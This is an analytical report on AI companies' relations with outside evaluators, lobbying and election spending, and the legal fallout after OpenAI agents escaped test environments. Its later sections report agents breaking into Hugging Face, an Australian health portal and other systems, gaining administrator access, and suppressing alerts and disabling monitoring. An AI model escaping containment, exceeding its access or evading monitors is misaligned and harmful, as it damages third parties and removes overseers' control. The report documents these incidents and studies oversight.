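In May 2026 METR concluded that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey about how useful its model was, which METR thought was too small and poorly framed to reveal much about the overall risk. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do the whole job. Three months later Anthropic gave METR far more data, and in October it gave METR desk space. An evaluator that gets more access after criticising a company is in a healthier position than one that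 loses its contract.

But the criticism in May did Anthropic little harm, because METR was disputing an argument, not declaring a model too dangerous to release. The November findings came two weeks before Anthropic's stock market listing, when a bad report could have been very expensive. Even then, investors might not have been alarmed to learn that a company was improving its products twice as fast as before. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

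Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, the company had already crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands. A harder case may arise if Anthropic disagrees with Cotra. METR's embedded team could then examine the internal discussion and say publicly which side the evidence supports.

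Smaller signs would also be informative. Apollo could report that OpenAI had refused an attestation and name the subject. Transluce could list the access it requested but did not get, as it has promised. METR could publicly dispute a redaction. If evaluators exercise these rights and the companies still renew their contracts, outsiders will have some reason to trust the next favourable report. If several years of embedded evaluation produce no public disagreement, the most likely explanations are that the scopes were too narrow or that the evaluators had learned to censor themselves.

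METR can't do this work without access from the companies, though it doesn't need their money. It has some protection, since only a handful of groups are qualified and a company would have trouble replacing METR without people noticing. Smaller evaluators such as SecureBio have less protection, and they are also the ones that need permission to publish.

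## What companies ask of lawmakers

Legislators could replace the contracts that METR and Apollo work under with legal duties, as Illinois has begun to do, so AI companies care a great deal about what legislators write. Their government affairs departments look after that interest.

### From a bill to a position

Suppose a state senator introduces a bill that requires every large AI developer to publish a full outside audit once a year. A developer's government affairs staff would typically respond like this:

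1. They spot the bill and ask the company's lawyers and engineers what it would cost, including which secrets a full report would reveal.
2. They recommend a position, which may be support, opposition, silence or "support if amended".
3. They draft replacement text, perhaps a clause that lets the company remove trade secrets.
4. Lobbyists take the text to the senator, the committee's staff and the governor's office.
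5. A trade group raises objections that the company would prefer not to make in its own name.
6. At the next election, the company or its executives may give money to groups that support friendly candidates.

The amendments a company requests often matter more than whether it finally supports a bill. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and keep the ability to shut a model down. Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. Its requests included dropping a proposed new agency and most of the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Wiener accepted many of the changes. Dario Amodei then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic's requests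 weakened the bill but may also have made it more workable, and people still disagree about which effect mattered more.

Federal law makes companies report their lobbying every quarter. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June names seven lobbyists and about 15 bills, on subjects from chip exports to children's safety. Its *Lobbying Report* (2026) for January to March listed contacts only with Congress and the White House. The later report added the Treasury and Commerce departments, probably including Commerce because it imposed export controls on Anthropic in June. Those controls took the company's models offline and forced it to negotiate, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

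The first-quarter report also lists some of the lobbyists' previous jobs. One was the White House's liaison to the Senate until January 2025. Another was deputy chief of staff to a member of the House until January 2026, so he began lobbying Congress within about three months of leaving his job there.

Lobbying reports list the bills a company discussed but not its position on them, which is a serious gap. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a subject on the list doesn't show support or opposition, and that a spending total doesn't show that the lobbying worked. Letters, testimony and draft amendments are much better evidence of a company's position.

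### Who approves the position

Companies seldom explain who approves a position on a bill. Anthony Cimino signed both of Anthropic's reports. Ann O'Leary, once Newsom's chief of staff, signed a California filing by OpenAI (2026). It lists the company as a sponsor of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, a campaign committee. Signers vouch for the form, but someone more senior may have made the decision. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar now runs global affairs at Anthropic. Chris Lehane at OpenAI, Joel Kaplan at Meta and Kent Walker at Google have held similar jobs.

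Alphabet and Meta have told shareholders that a committee of directors reviews their political activity. It is not publicly known whether the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic vote on positions or large political gifts. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI regulation. That was more than six times what Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in all of 2025, and a board would normally want to discuss a payment of that size.

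OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee holds an approval right that might cover a letter asking a governor to weaken an audit law, but determining whether it does would require reading the contract, which is unpublished.

Personal donations don't need company approval. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes restrictive AI rules. OpenAI says they gave it in a personal capacity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). The distinction is legally sound, but Brockman also signed the White House Accord for OpenAI, and legislators are unlikely to forget his role there when Leading the Future spends money against them.

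The Brockmans had planned to give another $25 million but backed out after OpenAI's employees strongly objected. The employees may therefore have had more influence over this money than any director did.

Anthropic has a more conventional channel for its employees' money in AnthroPAC, a political action committee it formed in April 2026 that gives to candidates of both parties. Employees fund it voluntarily, with contributions of up to $5,000 a year each (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026)).

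### What the companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia each set a company record for federal lobbying between July and September 2026. The table gives the latest totals.

| Company | July to September 2026 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $5.9 million | The most of any large technology company that quarter |
| Google | Usually above $3 million a quarter | About $6.5 million from January to June |
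| Nvidia | $2.15 million | Its first quarter above $2 million |
| Anthropic | $2.11 million | $5.64 million since January, against $3.1 million in all of 2025 |
| OpenAI | $1.53 million | $3.75 million since January |

Meta's figure is from *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026), and Google's half-year total is from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which summarises the Financial Times. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the latest figures for the other three. It explains that these aren't strictly comparable because Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law, while OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the federal lobbying law. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, puts the three companies' combined total at $7.5 million, but they declared only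 $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to these different methods.

Google and Meta still have far more lobbyists. Fortune (2026) counted 307 at six technology companies in the first quarter, including 88 at Alphabet and 86 at Meta. But they lobby on advertising, privacy and competition as well as AI, so their totals overstate their effort on AI safety. Anthropic and OpenAI have narrower businesses, but they also lobby on data centres, procurement and copyright.

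In the third quarter, OpenAI lobbied on security assessments for advanced models, frameworks for overseeing safety, and antitrust protection for companies that share information with competitors, according to Infobae. The antitrust protection could help safety by making it easier for a company that discovers a dangerous weakness to warn its rivals. But a loosely written exemption could also let companies coordinate on matters unrelated to safety. The effect would depend on the exemption's wording, which lobbying reports don't include.

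Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, thinks companies lobby as much to win government support as to deter regulation (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026). The companies' lists of lobbying subjects fit her view, since they include power supply and government contracts as well as safety.

These are small sums for such large companies. Anthropic's record quarter of lobbying cost less than 0.002% of the money it had on hand when it filed to go public. Lobbying that delayed a costly rule by even a week would probably pay for itself, so lobbying budgets are a poor guide to how much a company cares about a bill.

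### The 2026 elections

Election spending was far larger. Much of it went through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total includes gifts from donors with opposing goals.

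Leading the Future wants light federal regulation and opposes a patchwork of state laws. It raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Besides the Brockmans, its main donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave a combined $50 million with their firm, an investor in OpenAI. Public First, the network that includes Public First Action, wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other supporters of AI safety.

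According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled at the time.

Leading the Future's 85% success rate is less impressive than it looks because many of its candidates held safe seats. The group did badly in several competitive races. Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, lost despite more than $4.1 million of its support. Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina and Aaron Flint in Montana, Republican House candidates it had helped in their primaries, lost in November (Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*). Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, had spent more than $1 million against Flint.

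The clearest contest between the two networks was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Two others who wrote state AI laws, Wiener and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in the House with Public First's help.

Donors also got less loyalty than they might have hoped. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the group's biggest beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails.

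A group that wants to stop legislation doesn't need to win over many legislators, though, because a bill has to pass both chambers, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and avoid a veto. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the technology industry, thinks the spending was meant to scare legislators away from the subject altogether. But politicians also have to worry about voters, two-thirds of whom said in the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Attacking a supporter of regulation may well have become riskier since June.

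Meta set up its own super PACs for state elections and had committed about $65 million to them by February 2026. One is called Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California. The win rates above cover only Congress, so they don't include Meta's state candidates.

xAI's owner spent more than any of them. Elon Musk put over $445 million into the election, including roughly $224 million for Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). He has many other political interests, so it would be a mistake to count all of this as spending on AI policy.

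Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation. This is wrong for the two main AI networks, because Public First spent more than its rival. His claim is stronger if it includes lobbying and the donors' wider political giving, although much of that money went to other subjects.

### Public statements and positions on bills

Almost every AI company says it supports sensible regulation, so its positions on specific bills are more useful evidence of what it wants from lawmakers. The table covers two California bills, the European code of practice and federal override of state AI laws.

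| Company | SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | SB 53 (2025, now law) | Federal override | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | Asked for European or federal commitments to count as compliance | Asked for it in 2025 | Signed |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws; wants a national standard | Signed |
| Google | Opposed | No clear public position | Asked for it in 2025 | Signed, with complaints |
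| Meta | Opposed | Called it a positive step once it was law | Favours it | Declined |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No clear public position | No clear public position | Signed the safety chapter only |

**OpenAI** has changed its tone on regulation more than once. In May 2023 Sam Altman suggested to the Senate that a new agency should license the most capable models. In August 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, arguing that safety rules should come from the federal government and that the bill might drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that the bill covered any company doing business in the state, so moving would not avoid it. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous".

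OpenAI was friendlier to New York's RAISE Act and welcomed it when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Meanwhile, OpenAI's president funded the group trying to end the political career of the law's author.

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, seven weeks after it had traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. This went well beyond its March 2025 proposal, which offered voluntary cooperation with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. The incident may have changed minds at the company, but by September OpenAI may also have seen a national law as its best protection against a growing number of state laws. Its position on those state laws therefore matters as much as its call for mandatory rules.

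**Anthropic** has been more consistent. It endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, and Amodei publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. But Anthropic has not supported every bill in its original form. In June 2025 its co-founder Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act's fines could hurt smaller companies. Bores replied that the act did not apply to such companies. Anthropic welcomed the final version.

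**Google and Meta** have often argued their positions through trade groups. Both belong to CCIA, which wants a single set of national rules. Meta has been the most openly opposed to binding rules. It declined to sign the EU code, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Google signed but warned that the code and the act could slow AI in Europe.

**xAI**'s position is hard to classify because it is often just what Musk has said. He described SB 1047 as a tough call but supported it, unlike most of the industry. A year later, xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU code and attacked the rest as harmful to innovation.

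Less is known about the companies' own positions on the auditing laws of 2026 (Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405). Trade groups have again done some of the arguing. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, opposed an earlier version of AB 1405.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected developers from liability for some of the worst harms if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI testified in favour of the bill in spring 2026, and Anthropic opposed it.

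### Sincere concern or self-interest

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that industries often obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit, a practice now called regulatory capture. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, saying it used fear to win rules that would hurt startups.

This kind of capture depends on fixed costs. Suppose a new law required lawyers, auditors and reports that cost every developer $10 million a year. A company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 2%. The large company might be happy to pay if the law discouraged a few competitors.

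But the laws that Anthropic has supported do not fit this theory well. SB 53's revenue threshold exempts nearly all startups, and a company trying to keep out competitors would want it much lower. Clark's complaint about the RAISE Act is also evidence against the theory, since he worried about burdens on smaller companies.

The case that Anthropic is acting out of self-interest is stronger for its work on foreign competition. Both of its lobbying reports list export controls and "distillation", in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of another developer's model. Amodei has long argued for strict limits on selling advanced chips to China. He may be right about the security risks, but the limits would also help his company by holding back some of its competitors.

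Capture can also take the form of a weak law that blocks a strong one. The Revolving Door Project, a campaign group, accuses OpenAI of this and quotes a description of the company's policy blueprint as an attempt to shape regulation before real oversight arrives. The group goes too far when it says OpenAI spent its first-quarter lobbying budget to "stymie regulation", because the filings don't list what the lobbyists asked for. But OpenAI's record gives the accusation some support. The company asked for federal override of state laws before it called for mandatory national rules, and it backed a liability shield in exchange for publishing reports much like those SB 53 already required.

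A company can oppose a safety bill in good faith. Many academics and startup founders also disliked SB 1047, and someone can worry about AI while thinking a particular bill is badly written. People at the same company may also have different motives. A safety researcher may want a law because she fears an accident, while a lobbyist supports it because he expects a worse one next year.

Four kinds of evidence would help to separate sincere concern from self-interest:

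- **Support for duties that cost the company something.** Endorsing SB 53 was cheap for a developer that already published a safety framework. Supporting Illinois's annual audits would be stronger evidence of concern, because an auditor who can read unredacted documents may find something embarrassing.
- **The amendments it requests.** A sincere company might ask for simpler forms, longer deadlines for startups or better protection for secrets. If it privately asks legislators to remove penalties, audits or whistleblower protection from a bill it praises in public, its praise deserves little weight. Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing every letter and draft they send.
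- **Support that survives a bad year.** A company may change its mind about a law once the law has delayed one of its own products or helped somebody to sue it. None of the new state laws has yet put a company's support through a hard test of this kind.
- **Its position on federal override.** A company that simply wants one rulebook could accept a national law as strict as the strictest state law. A company that wants weak rules would insist on blocking state laws even if the national duties were minor.

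On present evidence, concern about safety explains Anthropic's positions better than a wish to burden startups does, although its requests on SB 1047 and its interest in limiting Chinese competition fit that explanation less well. OpenAI's record is harder to interpret because its statements have become more favourable to regulation, while several of its specific requests would have limited what states or courts could do. Meta's opposition is easier to interpret because it has mostly said it wants less regulation and has spent money to support that goal.

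The debate over the FRONTIER Act could provide evidence of the fourth kind. If Lori Trahan reintroduces the bill in the new Congress as a minimum standard that states can exceed, each company will have to decide whether to accept that or support only a national maximum.

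## How companies answer regulators after an incident

OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026. The next day it told the Australian government that one of its agents had got into a government health portal 12 weeks earlier. A company can sincerely want regulation and still be slow to report its own accidents, because admitting them can lead to a fine or a lawsuit. California's case against OpenAI is the best test so far of how open a frontier AI company is with an authority that could punish it.

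### From the first letter to the lawsuit

A group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, two weeks after the company said publicly that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. They argued that "facts already in the public record" pointed to possible breaches of consumer protection and privacy law, and asked the company to preserve its documents. According to Singh's *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, Brenna Bird of Iowa leads the group, which covers 15 states. That month Alabama, one of the 15, also issued a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence.

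Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with his own subpoena on 30 September. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving OpenAI's models. OpenAI replied that it looked forward to providing information about the incident and its response, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

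Bonta sued in San Francisco on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office names as defendants the OpenAI Foundation and the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC. It also allows for up to 100 others whom the state may identify later.

Suing the Foundation as well as the company could be important because of discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must give the other relevant evidence. The Foundation might have to hand over records showing what its Safety and Security Committee knew about the agents' earlier escapes.

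### What California alleges

The state makes two legal claims. The first is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. OpenAI had assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, the company broke its internal policies, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

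The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) summarises the state's argument that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs the testing's social value. This claim looks harder to prove, because an attack on one company is not obviously a harm to the public. Bonta's complaint therefore describes a pattern of intrusions into code databases, popular information websites and foreign government databases, and alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems at OpenAI.

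California courts have accepted broad nuisance claims before. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a ruling against three companies that had promoted lead paint for homes decades earlier, knowing it was dangerous. What OpenAI knew will probably matter in this case too, and the complaint points out that the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

The complaint is less persuasive where it criticises OpenAI for removing safeguards from models during experiments. Evaluators often do this deliberately, because they learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try. The stronger allegation is that OpenAI tested models without those safeguards in an environment it had reason to think they could escape.

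According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this was more than either OpenAI or outside researchers had made public. Bonta's office called the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), but the complaint says only that OpenAI lost control. An agent that ignored an instruction inside a sealed test, for example, might count as a loss of control without attacking anybody.

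Bonta also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling. According to the complaint, the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages to outsiders. According to NPR, the state accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

### What the court could order

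The state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up any profits from unlawful conduct and pay civil penalties. The penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted 80 violations and held both defendants responsible for all of them, the penalties would total only $400,000.

A court could count violations very differently, though. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted misleading materials one by one. If a judge counted each misled Californian customer as a separate violation, a million such customers would cost each defendant $2.5 billion.

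In California's lawsuit against OpenAI, an order to change how the company tests its models might matter more than any money it has to pay. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) that a judge could require better monitoring of agents, and that discovery could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that a settlement before trial could keep much of that account private.

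No court has ruled on any of these allegations, and the case had made no visible progress by early December. On 22 November, Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* reported only that Bonta had repeated his accusations in a newsletter. A defendant in California normally has 30 days after receiving a complaint to respond in court, so OpenAI's formal answer may not come before mid-December.

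### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI denies stonewalling. Spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack. Since July, OpenAI has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. Pusateri also told the Associated Press that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has found (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

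The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some basis. Anthropic and Meta have also reported break-ins by their AI systems. Anthropic is based in San Francisco too, so OpenAI's location in California doesn't explain the different treatment. But Bonta said in September that his office was examining both Anthropic and Meta, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, and neither company has disclosed anything like an attack by 700 agents.

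Both sides may be telling the truth about cooperation. A company can give several helpful briefings and still refuse to hand over a list. The first response to a large subpoena also often contains little, because lawyers usually negotiate what the subpoena covers and send documents in batches, and 47 days is not long for that process.

The figure of 80 weakens this defence, because OpenAI could hardly have given it without counting the incidents, so it probably has a list. It may have good reasons to keep parts of the list confidential, such as protecting other organisations that have not yet fixed their systems. But giving the attorney general a confidential copy would be much less risky than publishing the list.

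### The Australian health portal

The Australian case shows what happened when the affected organisation did not raise the alarm first:

- **18 June.** An OpenAI agent gained access to a government portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
- **August.** OpenAI discovered the access.
- **10 September.** OpenAI told the Australian government.
- **6 October.** A hearing examined the case.

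California uses the case to dispute OpenAI's claim that nothing else was as severe as the Hugging Face attack. The strength of this counterexample depends on what the agent reached, since exposing regional totals would be embarrassing but exposing individual patients' records would be far worse. Myrow describes a portal for health statistics, and International Business Times UK mentions non-public data, while the complaint refers more broadly to foreign government databases that store "sensitive health information".

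OpenAI deserves some credit for reporting the access, since a company that cared only about its reputation might have said nothing. But the agent entered the portal more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed the access within days, its engineers would have had another strong reason to stop the tests.

### Inquiries in Washington and Brussels

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, an FTC official confirmed on 30 September. Singh calls the investigation the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Because it covers the whole industry, it avoids OpenAI's objection that the company is being singled out.

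FTC investigations can take years, and the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception. It can place the company under an order, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Meta paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaching a privacy order of this kind. An FTC order on how companies test agents could therefore become a serious constraint, though not before several more generations of models have been released.

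The Senate inquiry into the Hugging Face attack can move faster. Senators can question executives in public and demand documents, and lying to them is a crime. But they can't fine OpenAI or order it to change a test. The inquiry may also change direction in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate.

The European Commission has sent requests for information, and the AI Act lets it fine a provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, up to the same maximum as for other breaches. A vague answer can therefore lead to a fine even if the incident broke no law. Companies also need to be careful about what they assume is confidential. In EU competition investigations, for example, legal privilege doesn't cover advice from in-house lawyers.

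### How long disclosure took

The table counts days from the start of each event. It gives a range where only the month is known.

| Case | Until the company discovered it | Until the company told those affected | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, from 11 July | 9 | Not applicable, because Hugging Face told OpenAI | 5 from Hugging Face, 10 from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Australian portal, 18 June | 44 to 74 | 84 | 110 at the hearing, if not earlier |
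| Anthropic's earliest known intrusion, April | Date not known | Date not known | 91 to 120 |

Meta has also disclosed an escape from a test environment, but reliable dates for calculating its delays are missing, as they are for Google.

OpenAI came forward fastest in the one case where another company, Hugging Face, had already gone public. It did so five days after Hugging Face and one day after tracing the attack to its own agents. This was prompt, but other investigators might also have traced the attack to OpenAI by then.

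Slow detection explains at least half of the Australian delay, since at least 44 of the 84 days passed before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. Better monitoring would have shortened that part, however candid the company was. OpenAI controlled the other 10 to 40 days. It needed some of that time to check its logs and find the right officials, but a first warning can be short. Even "we think our agent entered your system on 18 June and are investigating" would have let the Australians start checking for themselves.

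Anthropic's case is harder to judge. Three to four months is a long time, but outsiders don't know when the company discovered the intrusion, so they can't tell whether it was slow to notice it or slow to report it.

### OpenAI's disclosure framework

In September OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing incidents like these. Pusateri told the Associated Press it was a way to identify when agents act against the company's instructions or goals. That month OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity for unexpected behaviour, notified the organisations affected and published its findings, which gives a rough idea of the process. In late September it disclosed in this way that agents had interacted unexpectedly with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

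This goes further than the state reporting laws, which don't count most incidents unless somebody is hurt. It also separates the decision about whether an agent misbehaved from the decision about whether the company was legally at fault, which a company might otherwise treat as one. So OpenAI can tell a website's owner that an agent acted without permission while its lawyers are still arguing about liability.

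OpenAI still decides which incidents to disclose and how much to say. Some are too minor for a public notice, such as an agent's failed attempt to open a blocked website. But OpenAI gave California a figure of "over 80" incidents, more than it has disclosed publicly, and readers can't tell how serious the rest were. It could publish regular totals by severity, showing how many agents broke a rule inside a test, how many reached the internet, and how many entered somebody else's system. Those totals would reveal few secrets and would show whether the incidents were all attacks or mostly minor failures.

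The framework also depends on the monitors working. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Bonta quotes this report in his complaint.

### How honesty becomes evidence

Much of California's case comes from what OpenAI chose to disclose. The complaint draws on the October report, the company's warnings about cyberattacks, and a later research paper, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Alabama's subpoena also uses OpenAI's disclosures, defining the incident partly by reference to the company's blog post (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

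American courts generally allow one side to use the other's statements against it. Suppose a company writes in a public report, "We knew agents could reach the internet from this test." Other developers who read this may fix the same weakness, but a plaintiff's lawyer will quote it to prove that the harm was foreseeable. At least eight states are already suing OpenAI over other alleged harms from ChatGPT, so its lawyers also have to consider how each sentence of an incident report might be used in those cases.

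Legal privilege protects some internal reviews. A company can usually keep confidential what its employees tell its lawyers to get legal advice, and much of what its lawyers prepare for an expected lawsuit. But privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts. If an engineer writes a memo telling a company lawyer that a test environment had a hole in it, the state may be unable to obtain the memo, but it can ask the engineer under oath whether there was a hole.

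Legal privilege is also unreliable for reviews that serve several purposes. After hackers stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired a security company to investigate. A federal judge ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have needed a similar investigation even without lawsuits. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. The ruling gives companies a reason to show sensitive reports to fewer people, so the engineers who could prevent the next accident may never read them.

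Giving a privileged report to a regulator is also risky. In 2004 a California appeals court held that the healthcare company McKesson had lost its privilege over an internal review by giving it to federal investigators, even though the investigators had signed confidentiality agreements. If OpenAI gave Bonta a privileged account of the 80 incidents, it might have to give the same account to anyone else who sues.

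This is a reasonable explanation for some of OpenAI's caution, but it doesn't excuse withholding basic facts, such as the date of an incident and the system that an agent entered, because privilege wouldn't protect those. In California, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's later fix to prove that it had been negligent, so fear of lawsuits is a poor reason to delay a repair.

Hiding an incident from a regulator can bring heavier penalties than disclosing it. In 2016 hackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the FTC was investigating an earlier breach. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and hid the new theft from the FTC. A new chief executive disclosed it a year later. Uber paid the states $148 million, and a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation.

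On the public evidence, OpenAI's conduct is nowhere near that, but its reticence has already hurt it. Bonta's office said the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg" because the company had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). When a company admits to a total without saying what it includes, people tend to imagine the worst.

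### Protected reporting

Aviation has a partial solution to this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator agreed not to use the reports to punish them. A pilot who breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within 10 days can also avoid a penalty if the regulator finds out some other way. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

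CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, protects companies that file the reports it requires. A company keeps any legal privilege when it files, and nobody can use the report as evidence in court. The protection doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a prosecutor can still subpoena the server logs.

A confidential reporting system for AI could send reports to a technical agency with no power to punish. OpenAI would give the agency all 80 or so cases, with transcripts, and the agency would look for common causes and warn other developers. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations during badly configured tests that date back to April. If Anthropic had noticed an intrusion at the time and reported it confidentially, OpenAI might have checked its own test environments before July.

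The main drawback of a protected system is that authorities would lose some useful evidence. Bonta learned about the 80 losses of control because OpenAI told him, and under such a system he might not have been able to use that admission in court. He could still have investigated the incidents, but he would have had to discover them independently. Victims could find it harder to win compensation, and the public might learn less, especially if companies put everything embarrassing into a confidential report.

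Regulators can also become too forgiving. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines told the aviation regulator, under a voluntary disclosure programme, that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It kept flying some of them for another week, and a friendly supervisor at the regulator knew. Two of the regulator's inspectors told Congress the next year, and the airline eventually paid $7.5 million.

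Conditions would reduce these drawbacks. Protection could apply only if a company reports an incident within days of discovering it, warns everyone affected and stops the dangerous activity. It should not cover reckless conduct or false statements to the public. Under these conditions, OpenAI would probably have lost protection for the Australian case if it waited more than a few days after discovery to tell the government. California could still have brought its claim that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards, since that claim concerns what the company told the public before the attack.

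## What scrutiny costs a company and what it earns

Outside scrutiny may lead to lawsuits, delay a model, take up staff time, expose trade secrets or let a rival get ahead. Companies rarely put a price on any of this, but Anthropic's stock market filing and OpenAI's attempts to raise money now give outsiders enough figures to make some rough estimates.

Staff time is probably the smallest cost of scrutiny. Two Anthropic researchers helped METR study the company's pace of research from 12 August to 29 October. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's revenue per employee at $6.6 million over 12 months. At that rate, the two researchers' time was worth about $2.8 million if they did nothing else for those 11 weeks. Top researchers may be worth several times the average employee, but even at ten times the average, the total would be $28 million, which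 is small for a company that took in $17 billion in a quarter.

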